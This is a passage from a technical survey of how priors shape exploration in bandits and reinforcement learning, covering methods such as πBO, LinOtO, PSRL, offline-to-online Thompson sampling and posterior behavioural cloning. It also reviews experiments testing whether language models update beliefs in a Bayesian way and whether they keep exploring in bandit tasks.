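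In experiments, good priors reduced πBO's error by up to a factor of ten compared with an ordinary method that started from the prior's best guess. With a narrow prior placed in the worst region, πBO recovered to about the same error as the ordinary method within 100 trials. On an image classification task, πBO did better after 4 trials than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did after 50.

The same idea works in the two-arm example. If the agent raises its prior for B to the power $10/t$ from round 10 on, Thompson sampling tries B within 50 rounds in about nine runs out of ten, even though the agent has no evidence against the prior. But the schedule also removes a correct prior. If B's mean is 0.2, the agent soon explores B almost as if it had no prior.

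### A safe baseline

Another approach is to limit how much reward the agent may lose while it explores. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) does this for problems where expected reward is a weighted sum of an action's $d$ features. Its algorithm, LinOtO, extends Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvári's 2025 method for ordinary bandits.

The safe baseline is the pessimistic action, the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward, computed from the offline data. Chandak and colleagues prove that, with high probability, its mean reward is at most about $d/\sqrt m$ below the average reward of the logged actions, where $m$ is the number of logged rewards. This guarantee is weak for small logs because of its constants. With $d=20$ and 95% confidence, the bound on the shortfall is below 1, the full range of possible mean rewards, only if the log has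 more than about 25,000 rewards.

LinOtO sets a target slightly below the reward that the safe action guarantees and keeps a budget:

1. In each round, it adds up the lower confidence bounds of all the actions so far and of the most optimistic action available now.
2. It subtracts the target reward for the same number of rounds.
3. If the result is positive, it takes the optimistic action, which has the highest upper confidence bound.
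4. Otherwise, it takes the pessimistic action, which adds to the budget.

Suppose the safe action guarantees a reward of 0.50 and the target is 0.48. Each safe round adds 0.02 to the budget. An exploratory action with a lower bound of 0.20 would use 0.28, so the agent can take it after about 14 safe rounds. In the two-arm example, A is a natural safe action. Even if the agent assumes that B might give no reward, it can pull B once every 25 rounds and still average 0.48.

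As the agent learns, the lower bounds of good actions rise above the target, and exploration no longer uses up the budget. The number of safe rounds is therefore bounded independently of the horizon, up to logarithmic factors. Total regret against the best action is of order $d\sqrt T$, as for a standard upper-confidence algorithm, plus a term that barely grows with the horizon. The loss per round against the average logged reward is at most of the same order as that of an agent that always takes the pessimistic action, and it shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$. A lower target lets the agent explore sooner, which improves the guarantee against the best action but weakens the one against the logged average.

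Chandak and colleagues tested LinOtO on 100 actions with $d=20$ and a log of 100 rewards from ten suboptimal actions. It stayed close to the pessimistic policy in the early rounds, and over 8,000 rounds its regret levelled off like that of the upper-confidence algorithm. When the log included the best action, the pessimistic policy did best, with almost no regret, and LinOtO had slightly more because it explored. The results are averages of only five runs.

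The method protects against a log of mediocre actions, but its proofs assume that rewards have not changed since the log was made. Chandak and colleagues leave such changes to future work. If arm A's reward had fallen since, the lower bound from the log could be too high, and the action the method treats as safe might not be. LinOtO also keeps the highest lower bound it has computed for each action, so later results would not lower it.

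## What changes when actions have delayed consequences?

In a bandit, a pull changes what the agent knows but not the choices it faces next. In many other problems, an action also affects what the agent faces later. A headline that promises too much may get a click today but lose the reader's next ten visits. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then gives a reward and moves the agent to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. An episode lasts $H$ steps, after which the agent starts again. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state and step, and its value is its average total reward per episode. A bandit is an MDP with one state and $H=1$.

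### Sampling a whole environment

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) applies Thompson sampling to an entire MDP. Malcolm Strens proposed it in 2000 as a heuristic, and Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, gave the first bound on its regret. The prior covers every unknown reward and transition probability. If an action can lead to three different next states, for example, a Dirichlet prior keeps a pseudo-count for each, and every observed move adds one to a count. In each episode, the agent goes through four steps:

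1. Sample one complete MDP from the posterior.
2. Work backwards from the last step to find the best policy for that MDP.
3. Follow this policy for the whole episode.
4. Update the posterior with all the rewards and moves it observed.

Step 2 is ordinary planning in a known environment, so it takes far less computation than finding the Bayes-optimal policy.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a row of states, 20 steps from each end, and an episode lasts 20 steps. One end gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent thinks each end is equally likely to have the reward. Under PSRL, it draws a hypothesis, walks straight to one end and learns where the reward is, so it goes to the correct end in every later episode. If it drew a new hypothesis at every step, it would move left or right at random and reach an end only if all 20 draws agreed, which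 has a 1 in 524,288 chance of happening in each episode. Russo and colleagues use a similar chain to warn against resampling within an episode.

Random exploration fails in the same way. In the example from *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014), the agent starts at one end of a chain and the reward is at the other. With 20 states, an agent acting at random needs 19 correct moves in a row to reach the reward, which takes 524,288 episodes on average. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) shows that an optimistic agent, which assigns the highest possible value to whatever it hasn't tried, learns the best policy within 20 episodes. The paper calls such planned, multi-step exploration "deep exploration."

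Some tasks have no natural episodes, so the algorithm in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (2017) uses two stopping rules to determine when to draw a new sample. One of them limits how fast the intervals between draws can grow.

Committing to one sampled plan for a whole episode also makes a biased prior slower to correct, because the wait before trying an unlikely plan is now measured in episodes rather than steps. The agent tries a plan that has posterior probability 1/452 of being best about once every 452 episodes, which is 45,200 steps if an episode has 100.

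### Regret compared with optimistic algorithms

The sharpest guarantee for PSRL dates from September 2026. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, consider $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. Up to constants and logarithms, they prove that PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}+S^2AH^2$$

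No algorithm can improve on the bound's first term for every prior, so PSRL is optimal in the long run. The bound holds for any prior, including one in which a result in one state changes beliefs about all the others. Earlier bounds either grew faster with the number of states or assumed that the prior treats states as independent. The theorem assumes that the agent samples exactly from its posterior and plans exactly, and that the true environment is drawn from the agent's prior.

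With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 20,000 episodes, and the second term stays larger than the first until 320,000 episodes, even if we ignore the constants.

The proof starts from the same fact as the bandit proofs, that the sampled environment and the true one have the same distribution given the history. The best achievable value is therefore the same in both on average, so the expected regret equals how much higher the value of the agent's plan is, on average, in the sampled environment than in the true one. This difference is hard to bound because a single draw supplies both the transition probabilities and the values of the states they lead to, so their errors can be correlated. Goo and Hong compare both the sampled and the true transition probabilities with the frequencies the agent has observed. This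 confines the correction that scales poorly with the number of states to a term that they can show stays small.

Optimistic algorithms plan for the most favourable environment consistent with the data. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that if an optimistic algorithm has a regret bound proved in the standard way, PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice that bound. They also explain why PSRL tends to do better in simulations. Suppose each episode sends the agent to one of 100 states at random, each with its own reward. After 10,000 episodes, the agent knows the average reward to within about 0.01, but it has visited each state only about 100 times, so it knows each state's reward only to within about 0.1. An algorithm that is optimistic about every state separately overestimates the average by 0.1, although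 the hundred estimates are very unlikely to all be too low. A sample from the posterior is too high in some states and too low in others, so the errors mostly cancel.

Optimism has the advantage of not needing a prior. UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm from 2017, achieves the best possible regret rate in every fixed environment. Goo and Hong's bound averages over the prior, so it doesn't cover an agent whose pretrained prior is wrong. Osband and colleagues show that PSRL's regret still grows at roughly $\sqrt T$ in any single environment to which the prior gives positive probability, but the guarantee is weak if that probability is low.

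### Posterior sampling without a model

Learning every transition probability is impractical when there are many states. Q-learning instead estimates the total future reward the agent can expect after taking each action in each state (the Q-value). *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) gives each Q-value a normal posterior. The agent draws a value for every action in its current state and takes the action with the highest draw. After $n$ visits to a state-action pair, the update moves its estimate a fraction $(H+1)/(H+n)$ of the way towards the newly observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state.

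The agent draws fresh values at every step, which seems to risk the random walk in the chain. As one safeguard, the deliberately optimistic prior starts every estimate at $H$, the largest possible total reward, and the updates pass high estimates for later states back to earlier ones.

Agrawal and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$ over $T$ steps in any environment, which is $H$ times the known lower bound. The best Q-learning methods with upper-confidence bonuses match the lower bound. Posterior sampling did better than an upper-confidence version in experiments on a chain, but those experiments used a simpler update than the theorem does. The theorem's posterior is also very wide. For $H=10$, the value of an untried action has a standard deviation of about 253, although no total reward can exceed 10, and it takes 64,000 visits to bring that down to 1.

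### States the offline data never reached

A log covers only the states that the earlier policy visited. If the prior treats states independently, the posterior for every other state still equals the prior, however long the log is. The prior for those states then determines whether the agent ever visits them.

Take a robot that earns 0.5 per episode by using a corridor it knows well. There is also a shortcut through five doors, and it earns 1 if it gets through all of them and nothing if one is locked. The log contains no trips through the shortcut. In fact all five doors are always open. Suppose the prior for each door is uniform, so the robot considers every probability of opening equally plausible. PSRL tries the shortcut only when the five sampled probabilities multiply to more than 0.5, and this happens once in about 1,330 episodes:

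$$1-\tfrac12\sum_{i=0}^{4}\frac{(\ln 2)^i}{i!}\approx 0.00075$$

The robot loses about 665 in reward before its first attempt. With one door instead of five, it would try the shortcut in half of all episodes. A prior that looks neutral about each state can therefore be very pessimistic about a distant reward. Under a Beta(9,1) prior for each door, with a mean of 0.9 and a strength of only 10, the robot would take the shortcut in about 75% of episodes from the start. If the doors are locked, the robot wastes some trips under that prior, and it could lose much more reward if an unvisited state were a trap.

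Offline algorithms usually make the pessimistic choice on purpose. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard rule, which estimates the value of an action from the data and then subtracts a penalty:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\hat P\hat V(s,a)-\Gamma(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $\hat P\hat V$ is the estimated value of the next state, and the penalty $\Gamma$ grows with the uncertainty. Optimistic online algorithms add a similar term as a bonus. Pessimism makes sense for a policy that will never learn again, because an overestimate would go uncorrected. Once the agent can act, the penalty keeps it away from the shortcut, so it gets no data there and the penalty never shrinks.

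*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that even in offline learning, pessimism can make policies generalise worse. It proposes a method that samples possible environments from a posterior and does not penalise uncertain actions.

A prior that links states can also help, because a log that covers similar doors elsewhere in the building then provides evidence about these five. As with shared evidence in bandits, this works only if the states are actually related.

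### From offline data to online learning

An agent that stays pessimistic when it goes online learns slowly, and one that suddenly becomes optimistic can lose much of its offline performance. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it should do neither and should choose each policy with the probability that it is the best one. They prove a bound on Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret for MDPs whose rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ features. With $N$ offline and $T$ online steps, it is proportional to

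$$\sqrt{d^3H^3}\left(\sqrt{\frac{N}{C}+T}-\sqrt{\frac{N}{C}}\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors. The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how poorly the log covers what the best policies would do, where "best" refers to the environments that the posterior considers plausible. With 10,000 offline and 100 online steps, the expression in brackets is 0.5 if $C=1$, 4.1 if $C=100$ and 9.0 if $C=10{,}000$. Without any offline data it is 10. If a plausible best policy goes through states that the log missed entirely, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no credit for the log.

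Hu and colleagues also show that an optimistic agent can lose a constant amount at its first online step, no matter how much logged data it has, and that a pessimistic agent's regret can grow in proportion to $T$. Thompson sampling avoids both problems on average over the prior. In practice, Hu and colleagues approximate posterior draws with networks trained on different random resamples of the data, and this outperformed existing methods on several benchmarks. As in bandits, though, Thompson sampling never takes an action solely to gain information, a limitation that Chen addresses with information-directed sampling.

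If an expert produced the log, what the expert avoided is evidence too. *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds this into the prior for PSRL. For a log $D_0$ of states, actions and next states, the starting belief about the environment $\theta$ is

$$p(\theta\mid D_0)\ \propto\ p(\theta)\prod_{(s,a,s')\in D_0}\theta(s'\mid s,a)\;\pi^{\beta}(a\mid s,\theta)$$

The last factor is the probability that an expert who knows $\theta$ would choose action $a$, and $\beta$ is the expert's competence. A common choice is to make this probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value.

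Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, that the shortcut gives a reward of 1 or that it gives 0. An expert with $\beta=5$ who knew the reward was 1 would take the shortcut 92% of the time. Each logged trip through the corridor therefore multiplies the odds against a reward of 1 by about 12, and four trips multiply them by about 22,000. If the earlier operator didn't know about the shortcut, these logs give the robot a badly biased prior. If the two hypotheses were equally likely before the logs, PSRL would take about 22,000 episodes to try the shortcut.

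This makes the estimate of the expert's competence important. In *Informed Posterior Sampling*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023) assume that the agent doesn't know how competent the expert is. They prove that regret grows at most as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. They also report that an approximate version of their algorithm needed only a small expert dataset to beat purely online algorithms on tasks that are hard to explore.

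### Combining a hand-built controller with a learned policy

A prior can also be a distribution over actions instead of environments. Robotics has many hand-built controllers that are safe but inefficient. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, combine such a controller with a policy that the robot is learning. Each outputs a normal distribution for every motor command, the controller with mean $\mu_\psi$ and variance $\sigma_\psi^2$, and the policy with $\mu_\pi$ and $\sigma_\pi^2$. The robot multiplies the two densities and samples its command from the result. This is also normal, and its variance $\sigma^2$ and mean $\mu$ satisfy

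$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_\psi^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_\pi^2},\qquad \mu=\sigma^2\left(\frac{\mu_\psi}{\sigma_\psi^2}+\frac{\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi^2}\right)$$

This is the same precision weighting as in the update for Gaussian rewards. Suppose the controller proposes a speed of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the policy proposes 0.8. If the policy's standard deviation is 1, the combined mean is 0.32, close to the controller's proposal. If the policy's standard deviation is 0.1, the combined mean is 0.78.

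The policy's mean and variance come from an ensemble of ten networks. In unfamiliar states the networks disagree, so the variance grows and the controller takes over. As training proceeds, the networks agree more and the learned policy gains control.

In simulation, the learned policy was 116% better than the controller at navigation and 282% better at a reaching task that also required the robot arm to keep its joints in a flexible position. Rana and colleagues then moved the policies to real robots without further training. On two routes through a cluttered office, the controller alone took 274 and 277 seconds, and the learned policy alone crashed on both. The two combined took 135 and 117 seconds, compared with 263 and 258 for a tuned version of standard navigation software. On the real arm, the combination succeeded in 98.2% of attempts, the same as the controller alone, while the policy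 alone succeeded in 78.6%.

The method depends on the controller's standard deviation, which the designer mostly sets by hand. Values between 0.5 and 1 worked best in the navigation task. With much smaller values, the controller always dominated and the robot never learned from its own actions. With values above 1, the controller gave too little guidance for the robot to learn at all. The controller's quality mattered less. A controller that headed for the goal and ignored obstacles still sped up learning, though it was unsafe, while a controller that acted at random didn't help.

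Multiplying two normal distributions can also produce an action that neither source would choose. If the controller steers left (−1) around an obstacle and the policy steers right (+1) with equal confidence, the combined command is 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. Rana and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using a distribution with several peaks.

Later work has mostly replaced the hand-built controller with a policy trained on human demonstrations, often a diffusion model, which can represent an action distribution with several peaks. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to improve such a policy through practice. Some methods adjust its weights directly, some train a small second network to correct its actions, and some change the random noise from which it generates them. Best-of-$N$ sampling leaves the policy unchanged,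 draws $N$ actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

### Imitation that leaves room for improvement

Most of these methods can only find good actions that the pretrained policy sometimes takes. Behavioural cloning, the standard way to train such a policy, copies the demonstrator's observed choices. In a state with few demonstrations, it can give probability zero to an action that the demonstrator uses. Suppose the demonstrator takes an action 20% of the time. About a third of the time, none of five demonstrations will include it. The cloned policy then never takes that action, and no amount of practice with that policy can show that it is good. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct environments in which, with too few demonstrations, cloning has at least a 50% chance of giving probability zero to an action that the agent needs to match the demonstrator.

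Their remedy is to model the uncertainty about the demonstrator. Start from a uniform prior over how the demonstrator might behave. If the demonstrator took action $a$ in $n(s,a)$ of $n(s)$ visits to state $s$, and there are $A$ actions, the posterior mean probability of that action is

$$\frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A}$$

The cloned policy is the most probable demonstrator under the same prior, so it gives zero probability to actions that were never demonstrated. If all five demonstrations took the same action, the posterior mean instead gives that action 67% and each of the other three 11%. After 500 identical demonstrations, the other three get only 0.2% each.

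Posterior behavioural cloning mixes a little of this policy into the cloned one. In the example with five demonstrations and episodes of ten steps, the theory sets the mixing weight at 10%, so each action missing from the demonstrations gets a probability of about 1.1%. Over 100 practice visits to the state, the agent has a 67% chance of trying any particular missing action at least once. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, before practice, the mixture has the same performance guarantee as cloning, up to a constant factor. Adding the same amount of random noise in every state can't match this, because it also disturbs the policy in states where the demonstrations are clear. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to reduce the noise as demonstrations accumulate, until the agent almost never tries the missing actions.

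Robot actions are continuous, so there are no counts to add to. Wagenmaker and colleagues train an ensemble on random resamples of the demonstrations and use how much its members disagree in each state as the measure of uncertainty. They then add noise of that size to the demonstrated actions and train a diffusion model on the result.

The test used 16 simulated household tasks from the Libero benchmark. The table gives average success rates before practice and with best-of-$N$ sampling, which uses practice attempts to estimate the value of actions.

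| Training method | Before practice | After 1,000 attempts | After 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cloning | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Same noise in every state | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Posterior behavioural cloning | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

The gains were smaller on three tasks from another simulator, Robomimic. On the hardest of them, posterior cloning reached 56.8% after 2,000 attempts, compared with 54.4% for standard cloning.

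One experiment used a real robot arm and ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. Over 100 practice attempts, posterior cloning improved from 7 successes in 20 trials to 13, and standard cloning from 3 to 5. On a second task, picking up a banana, posterior cloning finished with 16 successes and standard cloning with 10. With only 20 trials each, the difference between the methods is unlikely to be chance on the first task, but could be on the second.

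The wider policy might help by gathering better practice data or by offering better actions to choose from afterwards. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested these separately on the simplest Robomimic task, where the robot lifts an object. When the cloned policy gathered the data and the posterior policy proposed the final actions, the success rate was 82.7%, about the same as when the posterior policy did both (81.3%). When the posterior policy gathered the data and the cloned policy proposed the final actions, the rate fell to 29.4%, far below the 68.1% for cloning alone. On this task, the benefit came from having more actions to choose from, and practice data from the wider policy hurt when the final choice was limited to the cloned policy's actions.

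## Do language models give up their initial beliefs as evidence arrives?

A language model can supply the prior for an algorithm that then applies Bayes' rule to the results. It can also do the whole task itself, reading the past choices and results and naming the next choice. Its prior and update rule are then implicit, and researchers have to infer both from its behavior. Sequence models trained to predict rewards in past tasks come close to Bayes' rule because doing so lowers their training loss. A general-purpose language model has learned mostly from ordinary text, so it may not update in the same way.

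### A live test of priors from text

*LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* tested priors from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a Korean platform for online comics. The platform shows readers' comments to draw people to titles they haven't read. GPT-4.1's score for a comment, $\mu$, lies between 0 and 1 and is supposed to resemble a click rate. It sets the Beta prior through

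$$\alpha=1+\text{round}(40\mu),\qquad \beta=1+\text{round}(40(1-\mu))$$

Every prior therefore has a strength of about 42, no matter how clear the comment's appeal is. The developers chose 40 to make the prior's effect visible in sparse data and didn't tune it. In their logs, the median comment had 12 showings a week, and a quarter of comments had more than about 40.

The system counts only the clicks and showings from the last seven days. For a comment with 12 showings a week, the prior makes up 42/54, or 78%, of the posterior's strength. This share never falls, because old results expire as fast as new ones arrive.

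The scores are also far too high as estimates of click rates. The prompt puts typical comments between 0.10 and 0.30, but readers clicked on only about 1.8% of the comments they saw. A comment with a score of 0.2 starts from Beta(9,33), which has a mean of 0.21. The uniform prior starts further from the truth, with a mean of 0.5, but it is so weak that its estimate is more accurate after about four showings. Any gain in clicks therefore has to come mainly from how the scores rank the comments.

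The platform ran the test for four weeks in March and April 2026, with about 595,000 users in each of three groups. The first group had uniform priors. The second had priors adjusted for a comment's appeal to male or female readers, and its click rate was 1.5% higher in relative terms, a difference that could be due to chance. The third had priors that favoured comments conveying what is distinctive about a title, and its click rate was 5.7% lower, a difference that chance doesn't explain.

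The priors helped most when a comment had a little data. Among comments with 10 to 49 earlier showings, the gender-based priors raised the click rate by 9.5% and the title-based priors by 7.8%. With fewer than 10 showings, neither gain was clear. Beyond 200, the gender-based priors still raised the click rate by 3.1%, but the title-based priors lowered it by 4.2%. The title-based scores had no clear relation to the same comments' click rates under the uniform prior, so the system gave these scores the weight of 42 observations without evidence that they predicted clicks.

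### Using the model to group the arms

Most systems that combine language models with bandits treat the model's output as a belief about mean rewards. Kakaria, Kataria and Kotawala (2026), in *Structure, Not Belief*, argue that the output should only determine how the arms' draws are correlated. Correcting a wrong belief about a mean takes real observations, while a grouping of the arms is never added to the observation counts. The researchers also found that a model's advice depends heavily on the agent's early choices. On one set of problems, the model's top group contained four of the five best arms when its prompt included estimates from 30 rounds of Thompson sampling, but only 0.15 of them on average when the estimates came from 30 rounds of pulling the arms in rotation.

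Their agent pulls several arms at once, such as five articles for a page, and sees a result for each. It works as follows:

1. Run ordinary Thompson sampling for 30 rounds.
2. Ask the language model once to sort the arms into eight groups, given the average rewards so far.
3. Rank the groups by average reward, and assign a high correlation to arms in the same group and a lower one to arms in distant groups.
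4. In every later round, draw values for all the arms together with these correlations, pull the arms with the highest draws, and update each Beta posterior from real rewards only.

With groups from GPT-5.4, this reduced regret by 19% compared with independent draws on synthetic problems with 25 or 50 arms and 2,500 rounds. With groups from Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reduced regret by 41% on 200 real news articles over 10,000 rounds. A warm start that credited favoured arms with five imaginary successes did not improve results on the news task.

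Kakaria and colleagues then ran a control experiment that weakens their case. They replaced the language model with simulated groups of known quality. Groups sorted by the arms' true quality reduced regret by 13.9%, random groups by 13.8%, and groups that put the best arms together with the worst by 14.2%. On these problems, the information in the groups did not help.

The correlations help because they make Thompson sampling less random. The agent chooses by comparing draws, and if two arms have the same posterior standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the difference between their draws has variance

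$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

With $\rho=0.7$, the highest correlation in the experiments, the standard deviation of the difference is 55% of what it would be with independent draws. Shrinking every posterior standard deviation to 60% of its value reduced regret by 27%, more than any grouping did. After 25,000 rounds, the reduction had fallen to 3% for random groups and 1% for the shrunken posteriors.

The controls covered only the synthetic problems, so it is unclear how much of the 41% gain on real articles came from the model's knowledge of topics. The evidence against using beliefs is also narrow, since five imaginary successes is a very weak prior. Another method, which kept mixing the model's recommendations into the agent's choices, was more sensitive to errors. In the simulations, it reduced regret by 5.8% when the advice came from accurate groups but increased it by 10.5% when the groups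 were random.

A bad grouping can't bias an arm's counts, but it still affects which arms the agent pulls. In one test, grouping the best arms with the worst and ranking that group first raised regret by 16.5%. A safeguard that reduces the grouping's influence when the results conflict with it limited the increase to 1.8%.

### Coin flips as evidence

Predicting coin flips is the simplest test of updating when the model does it itself. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and Phi-2, 50 differently worded sentences each about a coin flip. They then measured the probabilities each model assigned to "heads" and "tails" as the next word.

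Every model started with a bias towards heads. Telling a model the coin's true bias did little. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60–80% whatever percentage the prompt stated. Instruction-trained models did better, mainly when the prompt stated 0% or 100%. Examples helped much more. Three example flips moved Llama 3.1 8B's predictions considerably closer to the true bias, so its initial belief seems to carry only as much weight as a few observations. Even 100 examples didn't close the gap completely.

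To see how the models weigh old evidence, Gupta and colleagues generated sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads was 0.75 for the first half and 0.25 for the second. Ordinary Bayesian updating of a Beta prior didn't fit the models' predictions. A version that multiplies both pseudo-counts by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each new flip fitted much better:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+\text{heads},\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+\text{tails}$$

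Here "heads" is 1 if the flip came up heads and 0 otherwise, and "tails" is the reverse. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-trained version. The highest of the eight reported values was 0.91, for the instruction-trained Mistral 7B. With $\gamma=0.88$, the initial belief loses half its pseudo-counts every five or six flips, so its influence fades far faster than under Bayes' rule. But the counts from earlier flips shrink at the same rate, so the prediction never rests on more than the equivalent of about eight flips.

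Forgetting like this solves one problem for an agent but creates another, because its estimates never settle. Even with unlimited observations of arm B, whose true mean reward is 0.6, an agent with $\gamma=0.88$ would have an estimate that kept fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.12. It would rank B below A's 0.5 in roughly a fifth of rounds.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come mainly from bad priors, not faulty updating. The fitted discounts, which give older flips less weight, would count against this conclusion if the coin were fixed. But the coin changed during this experiment, so discounting old flips was sensible.

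*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed 100 coin flips, one per turn, to seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and compared their predictions with Bayesian updating from a uniform prior. The smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often moved too close to 0 or 1. The prompt may explain part of this overshoot, because it asked the models to predict the next flip, and the best answer for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always "heads". A model that puts 95% of its probability on that answer may be choosing well rather than misjudging the coin.

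### Telling Bayesian updating from its look-alikes

A prediction that moves towards the observed frequency is weak evidence of Bayesian updating, because any running average does the same. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) used a stricter test. A Bayesian agent's current prediction must equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives heads 70% and would move to 80% after a head, it must move to about 47% after a tail, since $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.47\approx0.7$. Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this condition, and that their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data in the way that Bayesian learning requires.

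Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. The discounted average that fitted Gupta and colleagues' models passes it, so separating the two takes other tests:

| Test on a coin with a fixed bias | Bayes' rule | Discounted average |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions move towards the observed frequency | Yes | Yes |
| The average of the possible next predictions equals the current one | Yes | Yes |
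| The same flips in a different order give the same prediction | Yes | No |
| Uncertainty keeps shrinking as flips accumulate | Yes | No |

The order test is easy to run and gives a large signal. If we ignore the initial belief, a discount of 0.88 gives heads a probability of 35% after five heads followed by five tails, and 65% after the same flips in reverse order. With a discount of 0.47, the probabilities are 2% and 98%. Bayes' rule for a fixed coin gives the same probability for both orders. The tester has to tell the model that the coin doesn't change, because otherwise giving more weight to recent flips could be correct.

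Another approach is to check a model against its own stated beliefs. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked GPT-4o and a Claude model for a prior, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and a posterior. The reported posteriors were close to those calculated with Bayes' rule from the models' other answers. But in a related experiment, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the model gave the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. Bayes' rule then gives a certain posterior whatever the prior was, so a match on such a question wouldn't show how a model weighs its prior against evidence.

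*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured the correlation between changes in models' beliefs about an opponent and the changes that Bayes' rule predicts. The updates were approximately Bayesian at first, but the correlation fell as the games went on. Correlation can miss errors in the size of updates, since a model whose log odds always moved twice as far as they should would still score perfectly.

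*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), the most recent general evaluation, also finds that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. So models mostly update in the right direction, but they often change their beliefs by the wrong amount and give old evidence the wrong weight. Filbry and colleagues add that models with suitable tools could already make complex belief updates, which suggests that the model should set up the problem and leave the arithmetic to a program.

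### Models that stop testing

Correct updating doesn't help an agent that never pulls the arm it is wrong about. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested this with three arms whose rewards average 75, 50 and 25. In the version without noise, one pull of each arm is enough to identify the best. The arms' names were random strings in one condition and "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" in the others, either accurate or with the top and bottom names swapped. The table gives regret on a clothing recommendation task, as a share of the worst possible regret.

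| Model | Random names | Accurate names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

UCB1, which doesn't use the arms' names, had a regret of 0.15. A regret of 1.00 means that OLMo chose the worst arm in almost every round. It received a steady reward of 25 from "Highest" and had nothing to compare it with, so its observations didn't contradict the name. This is the same problem as in the two-arm case, except that the prior here comes from a word.

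Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model from 2026, did much better, usually trying every arm early. Names that drew on general knowledge, such as which clothes suit a user's climate, could still mislead it, and its regret rose to 0.56 when those names were swapped. Austin and colleagues ran only ten trials per condition. Adding a warning that names may mislead and an instruction to explore usually reduced regret when the names were wrong but increased it when they were right.

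The sign of the reward also mattered. Models explored much more when the rewards were −25, −50 and −75, even though the gaps between the arms were the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that models have learned to expect rewards on a certain scale, so they treat a negative reward as bad even when it is the best available.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found the same early commitment when a language model chose between two other agents to delegate work to, over 50 rounds and 30 runs. In most runs the model settled on one agent within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many of those runs it chose the worse agent. An upper-confidence rule concentrated on the better one. *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-2 picked the best slot machine less often than Thompson sampling did. Qwen3-4B picked the best machine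 89% of the time, but when there were two machines, the better one was always number 2, so a fixed preference for that number would have scored as well as learning.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated collecting evidence from using it. A player has four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time while the others show red half the time. After 2 to 15 unrewarded presses, the player names the biased button. The best policy finds the button in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the task were right in about 61%, and the best language model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well.

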